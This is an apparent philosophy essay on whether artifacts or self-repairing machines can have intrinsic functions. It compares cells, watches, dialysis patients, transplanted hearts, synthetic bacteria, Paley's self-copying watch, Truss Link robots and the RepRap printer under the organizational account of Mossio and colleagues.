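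Writers disagree about the first of the three classes. Bickhard and others hold that a flame contributes to its own maintenance. Others argue that outside conditions fully determine a flame's behavior, and that observers only read self-maintenance into it. Mossio and Bich leave the question open, though Mossio had earlier agreed with Bickhard. They accept that if a flame does help maintain itself, it too has an intrinsic purpose, in a minimal sense. They would still deny that its parts have functions, because a flame has no internal organization. On this theory, a thing can have a purpose even if none of its parts has a function.

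### From circles to constraints

Kant's contrast between parts that need one another and parts that do not is intuitive. The pieces of a rock survive when it breaks, and the components of a computer survive when someone takes it apart, but living parts mostly perish outside the whole. Mossio and Bich think this intuition is right but insufficient, because some lifeless systems also have parts that depend on one another. In the water cycle, clouds produce rain, rain feeds springs and rivers, rivers fill lakes, and lakes give rise to clouds, so each part helps to maintain the rest. If mutual dependence were enough, the water cycle would have a purpose of its own, a conclusion that at least one philosopher, Georg Toepfer, has accepted.

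Their solution is to separate what flows through a system from what directs the flow, an idea they take from earlier theorists. The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that an organism is open to matter and energy but closed in some other sense. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen clarified that other sense using Aristotle's distinction between material and efficient causes. In a reaction that an enzyme speeds up, the substances that enter the reaction are the material cause and the enzyme is the efficient cause. Rosen held that a material system is an organism if and only if it produces all of its efficient causes itself, even if its raw materials come from outside.

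Rosen's theory was abstract, and it was not always clear what should count as an efficient cause in an actual cell. Here Mossio and Bich turn to Stuart Kauffman, who had asked what it takes to get work out of a flow of energy. Fuel burned in the open only gives off heat. A heat engine gets work from the fuel because cylinder walls and a piston force the expanding gas to push in one direction. Kauffman argued that a self-maintaining system has to use some of its work to maintain its own equivalent of the walls and piston.

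Such structures are constraints. A constraint limits how a process can unfold, and the process does not alter or use up the constraint over the period in question. A slope constrains a ball rolling down it because the slope directs the ball and is unchanged afterwards. An enzyme constrains a reaction in the same way, but the reacting substances do not, because the reaction turns them into something else.

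The words "over the period in question" matter because the same thing can be a constraint on one time scale and a product on another. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an enzyme molecule takes part in 1,000 reactions a second and lasts ten hours. It is unchanged after any one second, so on that scale it is a constraint. After ten hours and 36 million reactions, it falls apart. Over a day, enzymes are therefore products, which the cell makes under the control of other constraints. This difference in scale allows an enzyme to be both a fixed structure that does a job and something the cell has to keep making.

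One constraint *depends* on another if the second channels a process that produces or maintains the first. Gambarotto and Mossio, following a 2015 paper by Maël Montévil and Mossio, use *closure* to mean that a system's constraints depend on one another for their maintenance, so that each relies on others in the set and others rely on it. Mossio and Bich identify biological functions with the constraints subject to closure.

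The water cycle does not have closure in this sense. It consists of water changing from one form to another, and it did not produce the ground whose slope and shape direct the rivers. Rivers do carve their beds, but Mossio and Bich argue that this does not give the cycle closure, since water would circulate even if rivers left their beds untouched.

This changes what "closure" means. Under the 2009 definition, a flame had closure and lacked only differentiation. Under the later definition, a flame does not have closure, because it generates at most one constraint, the flame itself, and closure requires several that depend on one another. The later definition therefore includes C3, the differentiation condition. The verdicts about hearts, flames and watches stay the same.

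### A cell and a watch, part by part

The later definition lets us restate Kant's contrast in tables. They cover three constraints in a cell (its membrane, its enzymes considered as a group, and its DNA) and three parts of a mechanical watch (the mainspring, a gear wheel, and the escapement, which is the catch that lets the wheel advance one tooth at a time). The part in a row *moves* the part in a column, in a broad sense of the word, if it directly affects what the column part is doing at the moment. It *makes* the column part if it channels a process that produces or maintains that part. A 1 means that the relation holds and a 0 means that it doesn't. The entries leave out a great deal of cell biology, but nothing that would alter the comparison.

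Moves, in the cell:

| | Membrane | Enzymes | DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Membrane** | – | 1 | 0 |
| **Enzymes** | 1 | – | 1 |
| **DNA** | 0 | 1 | – |

The membrane holds in the substances the enzymes work on. The enzymes use up these substances, which affects what passes through the membrane. Some enzymes unwind and read the DNA, and its sequence determines what they assemble.

Moves, in the watch:

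| | Mainspring | Wheel | Escapement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mainspring** | – | 1 | 0 |
| **Wheel** | 1 | – | 1 |
| **Escapement** | 0 | 1 | – |

The mainspring drives the wheel, which drives the escapement. The escapement holds the wheel back, and the wheel in turn keeps the mainspring from unwinding all at once.

The two tables are identical. Each has a 1 in four of its six places, and in each, every part acts on another part and is acted on by another. As far as movement goes, the parts of a watch are as closely connected as the parts of a cell. The watch's parts are also constraints in the full technical sense, because a wheel directs the spring's energy and is unchanged a minute later.

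Makes, in the cell:

| | Membrane | Enzymes | DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Membrane** | – | 1 | 1 |
| **Enzymes** | 1 | – | 1 |
| **DNA** | 0 | 1 | – |

The membrane keeps the building blocks of proteins and DNA concentrated enough for the cell to put them together. Enzymes carry out the reactions that make the membrane's molecules, and they copy and repair the DNA. The DNA is a template for the enzymes but has no direct part in making the membrane, hence the single 0.

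Makes, in the watch:

| | Mainspring | Wheel | Escapement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mainspring** | – | 0 | 0 |
| **Wheel** | 0 | – | 0 |
| **Escapement** | 0 | 0 | – |

Closure requires at least one 1 in every row and every column of the second kind of table. A 1 in a part's row means that the part helps to make another part, and a 1 in its column means that another part helps to make it. The cell meets this requirement, with a 1 in five of the six places, but the watch has none. In the cell, the membrane helps to maintain the DNA, the DNA is the template for the enzymes, and the enzymes make the membrane, which completes the loop.

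The rows and columns also show how *functional* differs from *useful*. If a cell could not make its own membrane and a laboratory had to supply one, the 1 in the enzymes' row under "Membrane" would become a 0, leaving the membrane's column empty. The membrane's row would not be empty, because the membrane would still help the cell maintain its enzymes and DNA, which would still depend on each other. The membrane would then be useful, as oxygen is, but not functional. An empty row with a filled column would represent something that the system makes but that does nothing for the system.

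Adding the watch's case to the last table would put a 1 in it, if we count keeping dust off the wheels as helping to maintain them. The case's row then has entries, but its column is empty because no part of the watch makes or protects the case. The wheel now has an entry in its column but still none in its row. The case and the wheel therefore do not form a closed pair, which would require the wheel to help make or maintain the case.

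### Purposes without Kant's restriction

The theory adopts Kant's second condition on a natural purpose almost unchanged. Kant required the parts to produce one another's form, and the theory requires constraints to depend on one another for their production and maintenance. As with Kant's tree, the raw materials may come from outside. The theory also keeps his distinction between a purpose that lies in the thing and one that lies in its usefulness to something else.

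The theory gives up Kant's first condition, at least in the form he gave it. Kant thought that seeing anything as a purpose means seeing its parts as possible only through the whole, and his only model for this was a maker with the whole in mind. In the preprint *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, Cuciniello (2025) describes the change as a reinterpretation of natural purposes that, contrary to Kant, puts self-organization ahead of design. The theory also drops Kant's restriction on the concept of a natural purpose, which he thought could guide our judgment of organisms but not establish what they are. Mossio and Bich hold that organisms have purposes as a matter of fact.

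Whether this theory is still Kantian is a separate question from whether it is right. On the first question, Gambarotto and Nahas (2022), in *Teleology and the Organism*, distinguish two ways recent authors have used Kant. Heuristic readers treat talk of purposes as a tool that leads biologists to mechanical explanations, and many of them add that Darwin supplied what Kant lacked. Naturalistic readers think that Kant recognized something real about organisms but could not fit it into his own system. Schelling and Hegel said much the same soon after Kant.

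The heuristic reading looks more faithful to Kant, but Gambarotto and Nahas argue that both camps break with him. Kant held that reason compels us to judge organisms by purposes, whereas a biologist can drop a heuristic when it stops being helpful. Few biologists now would want to defend such a compulsion, and those who reject it abandon part of Kant's view, as Mossio does. So the fact that Kant would have rejected the organizational account is no special objection to it.

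Kant had reasons for his restriction, and a theory that discards it should answer them. He presented the problem as an antinomy, a pair of principles that seem to exclude each other: we must judge the production of every material thing as possible by mechanical laws alone, and we cannot judge some products of nature, namely organisms, in this way. Gambarotto and Mossio follow McLaughlin's reading, on which Kant's science has no place for a whole that determines its own parts. Cuciniello claims that the organizational account resolves the conflict because it admits more than one kind of cause and uses the closure of constraints to fit mechanism and purpose into a single network.

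Gambarotto and Mossio respond to three standard objections to the idea that purposes in nature are real, namely that such purposes would require later events to cause earlier ones, someone's intentions, or a mysterious force. They reply that closure requires none of these. An enzyme made today helps build the membrane that will shelter tomorrow's enzymes, so each cause comes before its effect. Nobody has to intend this, and it involves only ordinary chemical forces. Mossio is defending his own theory, but the reply seems right on these three points.

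But Mossio and Bich say in a note that closure entails the self-maintenance of the whole, not its self-generation. Closure explains why a cell's parts go on existing, but not how a cell with parts related in this way came to exist. The second question is closer to what Kant wanted to know when he asked how such a thing is possible. An embryo's heart, for example, forms before there is any blood to pump, so whether a heart is there *because* it pumps depends on whether "being there" includes continuing to be there. Kant, as Kreines reads him, would say that explaining why a heart continues to exist misses the point. Mossio and his co-authors can answer that a standard for hearts needs nothing more, since a heart that stops pumping soon ceases to exist.

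A Kantian could also accept everything in the tables and reply that each 1 marks a part acting on another part by ordinary causes. The closed system then contains nothing a mechanist would reject, and calling the result a purpose is only a description we find helpful. Gambarotto and Mossio would point out that the system would not exist without the constraints, whether or not anyone finds that description helpful. They are right, since the cell's table has 1s in it and the watch's does not, regardless of our judgment. But the fact that a part helps to sustain what sustains it does not by itself show that the part is *for* doing so. That further claim is the first step of the watch-versus-organism argument, and Kant did not vouch for it. Gambarotto and Nahas think biologists and philosophers should take the naturalistic option more seriously, and they also say that the way to a scientifically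 acceptable theory of this kind remains open.

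## Is repair by humans what disqualifies artifacts?

Step 2 of the watch-versus-organism argument is that a watch neither produces nor maintains its parts, because people do both. A broken watch goes to a repairer, while a cut finger heals by itself. But depending on people for maintenance does not seem enough to deny a watch's wheel an intrinsic function, because some people depend on others in much the same way. Someone whose kidneys have failed may need a machine to clean their blood several times a week, but their heart still has the function of pumping.

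The comparison is confusing because an ordinary watch differs from an ordinary animal in four ways at once, and any of them might be what disqualifies it:

- Designed origin: somebody designed the watch.
- Outside repair: when the watch fails, somebody else has to put it right.
- Missing production: the parts of the watch do not produce one another.
- Outside goal: the watch is for something other than its own continued existence.

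### Who relies on which difference

Some writers in environmental ethics give the most weight to the fact that artifacts are designed. Biocentrists hold that every living thing, even a tree or fungus that feels nothing, has interests, meaning that things can be good or bad for it. Many of them argue that a tree's parts have functions, so whatever helps the parts perform those functions is good for the tree. Critics reply that the parts of a chef's knife also have functions, so by the same reasoning the knife has interests. In *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, Moosavi examines biocentrists' attempts to avoid this result. Gary Varner traces biological functions to natural selection and artifacts' functions to their designers' intentions. Paul Taylor calls a machine's goals "derivative" and a living thing's goals "original", which could refer either to the machine's designed origin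 or to the fact that its goals come from outside it.

Kant's second condition on a natural purpose excludes artifacts both because they are designed and because they don't produce their own parts. The second reason is decisive for Mossio and colleagues, whose condition C2 requires a system to help produce and maintain any part that has a function. Nicholson, like Mossio and Bich, writes more about the fact that an artifact's goal comes from outside it.

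None of these philosophers claims that outside repair alone disqualifies the watch. Kant mentions it as a consequence of the watch's inability to produce its own parts, and Nicholson lists it as one item in a longer contrast. Endnote xi of the 2009 paper even counts against the idea, since it distinguishes artifacts by their ability to last without upkeep.

### Seven cases

In some less ordinary cases, the four differences do not all occur together. A "yes" in any of the table's four middle columns means the case shares that feature with the watch.

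| Case | Designed origin | Outside repair or care | Missing production | Outside goal | Do its parts have intrinsic functions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch that nobody ever repairs | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Watch serviced every year | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Patient with a pacemaker | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Patient on dialysis | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Patient with a transplanted heart | no | yes | no | no | yes |
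| Crop that cannot reproduce without growers | partly | yes | no | no | yes |
| Bacterium designed in a laboratory | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

Mossio and colleagues do not discuss these cases, so the last column shows how their three conditions would apply. The patients' own body parts meet the conditions, though a replacement part or a machine may not.

If outside repair disqualified a thing, every row would have opposite answers in that column and the last one. Only the row for the watch serviced every year does. Most people picture that case when they think of a watch, which may be why the repair criterion seems plausible.

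The column for missing production matches the last column in every row, but this is not evidence for the theory, because C2 already requires production. The theory gains support only if we have some other reason to accept its verdicts. We have such a reason in the patients' case, since cardiologists treat a dialysis patient's heart as an organ that ought to pump, and supporters of the selected-effects account would agree. The designed bacterium is more contentious, because natural selection may never have acted on some of its parts.

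### The patient and the neglected watch

Dialysis removes waste from the blood in place of the kidneys. The patient's heart still meets all three conditions. Although the machine helps keep the heart muscle alive by preventing waste from building up, C2 requires the body to supply only *some* of the constraints. The kidneys fail only C1, so they still have the function of filtering but are malfunctioning. The dialysis machine meets C1 but not C2, so it is useful to the patient, as oxygen is, but not functional.

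Mossio and colleagues address the general worry about dependence in an endnote to their 2009 paper. They write, "Self-maintenance has nothing to do with 'independence' from the environment", and call the point obvious but crucial. A system maintains itself relative to a given environment, in which it can act on some of the conditions it needs.

Until dialysis became available, every regime of self-maintenance open to human beings required at least one working kidney. Now there is a regime that doesn't, so kidneys have gone from being indispensable to being merely functional, as eyes are. The 2009 paper allows for such changes, since it treats indispensability, too, as relative to an environment.

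A pacemaker takes over some of the body's control of the heart, which raises the question of whether the heart still has an intrinsic purpose. Holt sets out three conditions that organizational accounts place on such a purpose: the means and the end must both be parts of one closed system, the system must have some control over the relation between them, and the relation must help keep the system in existence. A healthy body exercises this control partly by changing the heart rate when blood pressure changes. If a pacemaker sets the rate, the body loses that part of its control but still adjusts how hard the heart contracts and how wide the blood vessels are. On Bich's view, which Holt cites, closure requires a system to have only some control over its organization, so the patient's heart still meets the conditions.

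Outside help can even add a function. Without medical care, the heart's thumping is a side effect. But Mossio and colleagues suggest that the thumping might have a *secondary function*, meaning one that a part has only in a more complex regime of self-maintenance, such as one that includes doctors. If a doctor hears a leaking valve and has it repaired, the sound has helped keep the patient alive, and so has helped maintain the heart that made it.

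These cases show that outside repair is not sufficient to disqualify a thing, and a neglected watch shows that it isn't necessary either. Suppose a repairer services one watch every year, while another of the same make is never serviced. If outside repair were what disqualified the first watch, the wheels of the second would have intrinsic functions simply because its owner neglected it. Yet the wheels affect one another in the same way in both watches, and no wheel makes another in either.

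### Transplants and the word "produce"

The transplanted heart is the hardest of the seven cases for the 2009 definition. C2 requires the body's organization to produce *and* maintain the part, but the recipient's body did not produce this heart. On a strict reading of C2, the heart would be useful but not functional, like a pacemaker.

One reply is that the definition concerns types of trait in classes of systems. Human bodies produce human hearts, even though a transplant recipient's body did not produce the donated heart. The reply also applies while the heart is in cold storage between two bodies. No living body is maintaining it then, but it still belongs to a type of organ whose function is to pump.

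The later version of the theory allows another reply, because it lets a constraint depend on others that produce *or* maintain it. The recipient's blood brings the oxygen and amino acids that the heart's cells use to rebuild their worn proteins. Like Kant's grafted bud, the heart therefore depends on the rest of the recipient's body from the moment the surgeon connects it.

The transplant and a mechanical heart both come from outside the body, need a surgeon, and pump blood. But the body supplies the transplant with what it needs to renew its tissue, whereas it cannot repair a worn bearing in the mechanical heart. If this is the difference that matters, then "produces" in step 1 of the argument must include the continual remaking of the parts a system has now, and cannot require that the system made them in the first place.

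Crops raise a question about reproduction rather than repair. Maize depends on people to sow it, because its kernels stay on a cob wrapped in husks and do not scatter. This dependence makes no difference to the functions of the plant's roots and leaves, because C1 to C3 concern how an individual maintains itself. Mossio and colleagues say that reproductive traits, such as kernels, have no function with respect to the individual that carries them. They suggest that such traits may have functions in a larger system of successive generations, although they admit that a theory of such systems still has to be worked out. For maize, that larger system would presumably have to include farmers, so the functions of the kernels may depend on them.

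### Organisms that people designed

Synthetic biologists design organisms. In 2010 a team replaced a bacterium's genome with one it had assembled from chemically synthesized DNA, and the cell lived and divided under the new genome's control. Other teams have engineered microbes to make a precursor of the malaria drug artemisinin. Varner's position implies that a thoroughly designed organism has no interests, because natural selection did not give its parts their functions. Moosavi finds this implausible and adds that Varner never explains why *natural* selection should be the only kind that counts. She also cites an objection from the philosopher Sune Holm, who borrows an example from Mark Bedau. Natural selection can act on the simple replicating crystals that form clay, but nobody thinks clay crystals have interests.

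In *The good of non-sentient entities*, Basl and Sandler focus on designed organisms. Something has a good of its own if things can benefit or harm it. Basl and Sandler hold that natural selection gives an organism such a good by organizing it toward ends, and they argue that there are no grounds for denying one to a synthetic organism, which is equally organized toward ends. But people also select the parts of ordinary artifacts for what they do, as a watchmaker chooses a wheel. The argument therefore applies to watches too, and Basl and Sandler accept that conclusion as the best solution to the puzzle.

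Taylor's word "derivative" does not seem to separate artifacts from organisms, because it can apply to organisms too. As Moosavi explains, Basl and Sandler distinguish two meanings. A thing is *use-derivative* if it exists only because it serves someone else's purpose, and *explanatory-derivative* if we can explain its ends only by mentioning someone else's intentions. Farm animals exist because they serve us, but it would still be bad for a sheep to have its legs broken, whether or not we cared. And a person's ambitions may be explicable only through what her parents wanted for her, yet they are her own.

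Basl and Sandler are right that designed origin does not disqualify an organism, but something else may still separate organisms from artifacts. Moosavi argues that the difference is that an artifact's ends depend on ours *constitutively* and not just causally. A car depends on us causally because it would not exist if nobody had built it. It depends on us constitutively because nothing it does would count as its function without a connection to our ends. Cars carry people, make noise and pollute the air, and carrying people is their function partly because that is what we want from them. If a car somehow popped into existence in a world without people, it could still move, but there would be nothing it was supposed to do.

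A Merino sheep depends on us in both ways, but for different things. Breeders gave it long wool suitable for textiles, and the wool's function as textile material depends constitutively on our ends. The functions of the sheep's heart and legs do not, although breeders helped produce the whole animal. Moosavi says that synthetic organisms likewise have some ends because of what we want from them, and others, such as maintaining themselves, that would remain if we lost interest.

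Her word "derivative" is broader than "derived" in "derived function". She calls a heart's ends derivative too, because they count as ends only by serving the organism's ends. The heart and the watch's wheel therefore both benefit something else, but the heart benefits the organism that contains it, while the wheel benefits a person outside the watch.

Moosavi's distinction gives sensible answers for crops, sheep and designed microbes, but it comes with a theory that Mossio and colleagues do not share. She holds that saying a part has a function already assumes that somebody or something benefits from it. She denies that causal facts alone, including facts about self-maintenance, can account for this benefit. Holm is more hopeful, and Moosavi reports that he considers the organizational account a more promising basis for interests than natural selection.

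Defenders of the organizational account can draw a similar distinction, and reach the same verdicts on these cases, without mentioning benefit. Even if engineers caused a bacterium's membrane to exist, its function on this account is to hold in the enzymes, because the enzymes renew the membrane. If the engineers all died, the enzymes would go on renewing it for as long as the cell had food.

### How much outside help is too much?

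A defender who says some outside help is harmless should be able to say when it stops being harmless. The theory's answer applies to one part at a time, not to the patient as a whole.

Suppose a simplified body had only four organs, each helping to maintain the other three. A table of which organ maintains which would have 4 × 3 = 12 entries of 1. If a machine replaces the kidneys, it helps the three remaining organs, but none of them maintains it. Those three still maintain one another, which leaves 3 × 2 = 6 entries among them. If a second machine replaces another organ, the last two still maintain each other, leaving 2 × 1 = 2 entries. A third machine leaves one organ and no entries. That organ depends entirely on machines that it does nothing to maintain, so on this table it has lost its function.

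Real bodies are harder to disqualify, because organs consist of cells whose parts go on making one another. Even so, the example shows that under the theory, the result depends on which parts still maintain one another, not on the number of machines itself.

Some organisms also depend on others to an extreme degree. Holt describes a mealybug, a small insect, that carries a bacterium called *Tremblaya*, which itself contains another bacterium, *Moranella*. To make the amino acid phenylalanine, *Tremblaya* starts the process, *Moranella* carries out the next step and passes the product back, and the insect finishes it. All three need one another for the amino acids that keep the insect alive. If needing outside help were disqualifying, *Moranella* would be a strange sort of organism, and Holt points out that such partnerships are the norm among living things. Bich's requirement of some control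 allows each partner to count as a system in its own right.

The word "some" may make the requirement too weak, because the parts of a machine can protect one another. An oil pump keeps a motor from wearing out while the motor's casing keeps grit out of the pump. If protecting a part counts as maintaining it, the pump and the motor form a closed pair and meet a requirement that was meant to exclude machines. A defender could insist that the protection is too slight to count, but would then have to say how much is enough. It seems better to require that the parts renew one another, as the parts of a cell do. The pump slows the motor's wear but never replaces worn metal. A body does rebuild the worn tissue of a transplanted heart, so the transplant still passes this stricter test.

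### Purposes that serve another organism

Many writers, including Nicholson, draw the line between watches and organisms at whether the goal comes from outside. Holt argues that this is the wrong place to draw it, because many purposes in living things are extrinsic too. She calls a purpose extrinsic if it serves a system other than the one the part belongs to, whether or not anyone intends it, so the term is broader than "derived function".

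Some of her examples come from biofilms, the communities that bacteria form on surfaces. On teeth, *Streptococcus gordonii* attaches early and switches on genes that recruit a later arrival, *Porphyromonas gingivalis*. Bacteria in biofilms also release signaling molecules that put the cell that makes them at a disadvantage and benefit the rest. Nicholson notes in a footnote that organisms in colonies might be an exception to his rule, and suggests that the colony is the system whose purpose counts. Holt accepts that some biofilms may be self-maintaining systems, although she thinks biologists know too little to say so with confidence. But she points out that a purpose intrinsic to the colony is still extrinsic to the individual bacterium.

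Parasites are a clearer example, because the host supports the parasite without being supported in return. One kind of barnacle invades a crab, castrates it and grows an egg mass on the underside of its abdomen. The crab then grooms and ventilates the eggs as if they were its own. Even infected males do this, and they also develop the wider abdomen of a female. Holt concludes that the crab's altered abdomen has the purpose of protecting the barnacle's eggs.

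She considers counting the altered traits as parts of the parasite, which would make their purpose intrinsic again. But by the same reasoning, a beaver's dam would be part of the beaver, because each depends on the other. The pond behind the dam would be too, along with the water plants that grow there and that the beaver eats. Assigning the disputed traits to the parasite alone would also make its conflict with the host harder to describe.

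Holt still distinguishes organisms from watches, arguing that extrinsic purposes in symbiosis differ fundamentally from those of artifacts. A bacterium can serve a biofilm only because it is already a self-maintaining system with purposes of its own. The crab's abdomen remains part of the crab, which grows it, keeps some control over it and continues to use it for protection. A watch's wheel serves the watch's owner but does not belong to any self-maintaining system.

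If Holt is right, serving something else cannot be what disqualifies the wheel from having an intrinsic function, because the crab's abdomen also serves something else. The difference is that the crab, unlike the watch, makes and maintains its own parts.

### Why watches need repairers

There is another reason to put missing production ahead of the outside goal. If Bickhard is right, a candle flame has its own continuation as a goal although none of its parts has a function. But on the organizational account, a system whose parts have functions must also have its own continuation as a goal, because a system whose parts produce and maintain one another maintains itself.

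As Kant argued, watches need repairers because nothing in a watch can make a replacement for a worn wheel. Needing outside repair is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that a system doesn't produce its own parts, since it also matters how much of the system depends on outside help. A dialysis patient needs help with the work of the kidneys while the rest of the body goes on making and renewing its parts, whereas a watch needs help with every part that wears out. The wheels of a watch that nobody ever repairs also lack intrinsic functions, because that watch can't make its own parts either.

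## Would a machine that repaired or copied itself have functions of its own?

Kant assumed that no watch produces another watch. Twelve years later, in *Natural Theology* (1802), the English clergyman William Paley imagined one that does. His book opens with someone who finds a watch on a heath, sees that its parts work together to show the time, and infers that it had a maker. In the second chapter, the finder discovers that the watch also makes another like itself as it runs, using a mould or a set of lathes, files and other tools inside its case.

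### Paley's answer

Paley wanted to prove that God designed living things. Living things reproduce, so he had to show that reproduction does not remove the need for a designer. He compares a watch that makes another watch to a stream that drives a mill. We might loosely say that the stream grinds the corn, but nobody would say that it built the mill. Likewise, the first watch drives the tools that make the second, but it did not arrange those tools or work out how the new parts should fit together.

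Paley then supposes that the first watch also came from a watch, and so on without end. He thinks an endless series of watches still cannot account for the design of any watch in it, just as adding links to a chain, even infinitely many, brings it no closer to holding itself up. Whoever made the first watch also made all the later ones, only "by one set of tools, instead of another".

This argument works for Paley's watches because each is like the one before. He concedes that tracing the series back would help if the difficulty shrank at every step. In Darwin's theory it does shrink, because complex animals have simpler ancestors and selection among varying copies accounts for the added complexity.

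Self-reproduction matters more on Kant's view than on Paley's. Paley infers a maker from the way a watch's parts fit together, and they fit just as well if the watch came from another watch. Kant denies that a watch is a natural purpose partly because it cannot make wheels or other watches, so a watch that made watches would weaken his case. He might still have refused to call it a natural purpose, because a rational being put the first one together according to an idea. But on the theory of Mossio and colleagues, the parts of such a watch could have intrinsic functions even if Paley were right that it had a designer, as the parts of a designed bacterium do.

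### Copying is not renewal

However, Paley's watch, as he describes it, would not meet their conditions. One of its wheels drives the lathe that cuts a wheel for the next watch, but if the driving wheel loses a tooth, the watch stops for good. The wheels fail C1 because they do nothing to maintain the watch, and they fail C2 because the watch does nothing to maintain them.

A mule, by contrast, usually cannot reproduce, but its body renews its heart for as long as it lives, so its heart has an intrinsic function. Reproduction is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for intrinsic function. A wheel might still have a function within the succession of watches, as a maize kernel might within successive generations of maize, but the 2009 conditions don't cover that case.

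Paley's self-copying watch would need only a few more abilities to meet the requirement that its parts depend on one another. Tools that can cut a wheel for a new watch can also cut a replacement for an old one. If the watch could swap the new wheel for the broken one, and renew its tools in the same way, its wheels and tools would depend on each other.

### Four kinds of machine

Real machines have some of these abilities without the others, so it helps to distinguish four kinds:

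- A *fault-tolerant* machine detects a fault and works around it.
- A *spare-fitting* machine replaces a failed part with a ready-made one.
- A *part-making* machine makes its parts from raw material and installs them.
- A *self-regulating* machine does the same and also controls when and how it does so.

The table shows how the parts of each would fare if it had only the abilities listed.

| Machine | C1: part helps maintain system | C2: system helps produce and maintain part | C3: system produces different parts with different jobs | Regulates its own production |
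|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-tolerant | yes, for a while | no | no | no |
| Spare-fitting | yes | no | no | no |
| Part-making | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Self-regulating | yes | yes | yes | yes |

When a computer's hard disk finds that an area of its surface has become unreliable, it stores the data in a spare area instead. The circuit that does this helps keep the disk working, so it meets C1 in the table. But each repair uses up some of the spare areas, and the disk can't make more or renew the circuit. Detecting a fault brings the disk's parts no closer to having intrinsic functions, because the disk still depends on a stock of factory-made parts.

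### Robots that take parts from other robots

For decades, engineers have built machines that assemble copies of themselves from ready-made parts. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier described a machine that would operate in a stockroom, pick up parts at random, check each against its instructions, and build a duplicate. He left out fuel and energy, and by one estimate the chassis alone would have needed 32,000 parts. In 2003 a team built a robot that could assemble a copy of itself from a few prepared subassemblies in 135 seconds.

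The most developed recent example is *Robot Metabolism*, by Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2025. Its senior author is Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University. The researchers set two rules for robot metabolism. A robot must grow by its own abilities, with physical help only from robots made of the same components, and it may receive only energy and material from outside, with the material in the form of robots or robot parts.

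Their building block is the Truss Link, a motorized bar 28 centimeters long that can extend by about half its length and has magnets at both ends. One link can only crawl forward and backward. Three can form a triangle, which can steer, and six can form a tetrahedron, which can topple over obstacles. A tetrahedron that picks up a seventh link and uses it as a walking stick moves about two-thirds faster down a ten-degree slope.

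The repair experiment tested whether a seven-link robot could cope when its walking stick lost power. The robot first attached itself to a spare link lying on the slope. The failing link then let go and rolled away. The robot toppled over twice, picked up the spare, and was walking again a little over six minutes after the recording began. Wyder and colleagues program a link to detach when its battery runs low, which they compare to programmed cell death.

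A human operator steered the robots from a keyboard in every physical experiment. Folding a flat arrangement of links into a tetrahedron took dozens of attempts, during which the researchers adjusted the course and the operator learned to control the robot. When an existing robot lifted the links from above, it formed three tetrahedra in ten attempts, after a long search for a working setup. In 2,000 simulated runs with random commands, no tetrahedron formed. Wyder and colleagues argue that enough random runs would eventually produce one, so links could grow without guidance. That may be true, but the argument leaves open how long this would take and whether the links' batteries would last.

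On this theory, the walking stick has no intrinsic function. It arguably meets C1, because it helps the robot travel, and a robot that travels in a place scattered with links finds more spares. But it fails C2, because the researchers built every link from bought components, and the robot neither recharges nor repairs the links. The robot is like a hermit crab, which finds an empty snail shell, wears it, and exchanges it for another. The crab put the shell on its back, but it did not make the shell and does not renew it, so on this theory the shell is useful to the crab but has no function.

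The joints between the links have a better claim to functions of their own, because the robots do make the joints. Wyder and colleagues let robots crawl off a 30-centimeter ledge and break apart on impact. Some put themselves back together, though several attempts failed. A joint directs how the links move, and links that can still move can restore a broken joint. But the joints are all of one kind and together sustain a single shape, much as the molecules in a flame sustain a single pattern, so it is doubtful that they meet C3. The operator also chose the moves that restored the joints.

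Wyder and colleagues think robots will have to maintain themselves because our economic welfare will depend on them and there will be too many for people to maintain. Serving that human purpose wouldn't prevent the robots' parts from having intrinsic functions, just as a farmer's reasons for keeping sheep don't prevent a sheep's heart from having one. The parts lack intrinsic functions because the robots take over finished links and don't make any themselves.

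### The printer that printed part of itself

Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath tried to build a machine that made its own parts. His RepRap printer makes objects from layers of melted plastic filament, including parts for another RepRap. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) reports that the first copy was running in May 2008. The original machine had printed all of the copy's plastic parts except a belt tensioner, which the copy printed for itself.

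Bowyer designed the RepRap printer to rely on people for assembly. He reasoned that machines are accurate and tireless but clumsy at assembly that a small child would find easy. His model was clover, which depends on bees to reproduce and gives them nectar in return. People would assemble new printers, which would make useful things for them. By 2010 Jones and colleagues estimated that about 4,500 machines existed, but they could not tell how many had come from another RepRap.

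The share of its own parts that the RepRap printer made depends on whether fasteners are counted. Sells (2009), in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, calculated 48% without them. Jones and colleagues add that nuts, bolts and washers made up 73% of all the parts, and that including them lowers the printed share to 13%. Sells thought that new print heads could raise his figure to 94%, but he expected motors, cable, the heating element and some electronics to remain unprintable until the far future. The project's website later gave a figure of 70%.

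Under the theory, functions depend on which parts help to make which, so these percentages don't answer the question about function. For example, a plastic bracket holds the printer's frame together, and the extruder, the unit that pushes out the molten filament, has a plastic body. The printer needs both parts to print a replacement for either. If an owner prints and fits new ones whenever the old ones wear out, each part helps to renew the other. Each also helps to keep the printer going, the printer supplies some of what each needs to exist, and the two do different jobs. Read literally, C1 to C3 imply that these two pieces of plastic have intrinsic functions, while the motors, which the printer cannot make, are merely useful.

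This result is awkward for anyone who wants to class the printer with the watch. The owner does have to load the filament, start the print and fit the part, but a dialysis patient also needs a great deal of help, and C2 allows for that. A stronger objection is that the patient's heart and liver go on renewing each other without help between treatments, at least for some days, until waste builds up in the blood, whereas a person has to act every time one part of the printer renews another. This is a large difference, but C1 to C3 don't specify how large it has to be.

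### What counts as raw material?

The comparison between the printer and the Truss Links assumes that making a part from filament is different from picking up a finished one. Jones and colleagues noticed that this distinction is hard to draw. They define self-manufacture as making one's parts from raw materials, and ask whether raw materials include etched circuit boards, plain copper-clad boards, or only copper, glass and resin. They leave this to the judgment of a reasonable person, as the law does.

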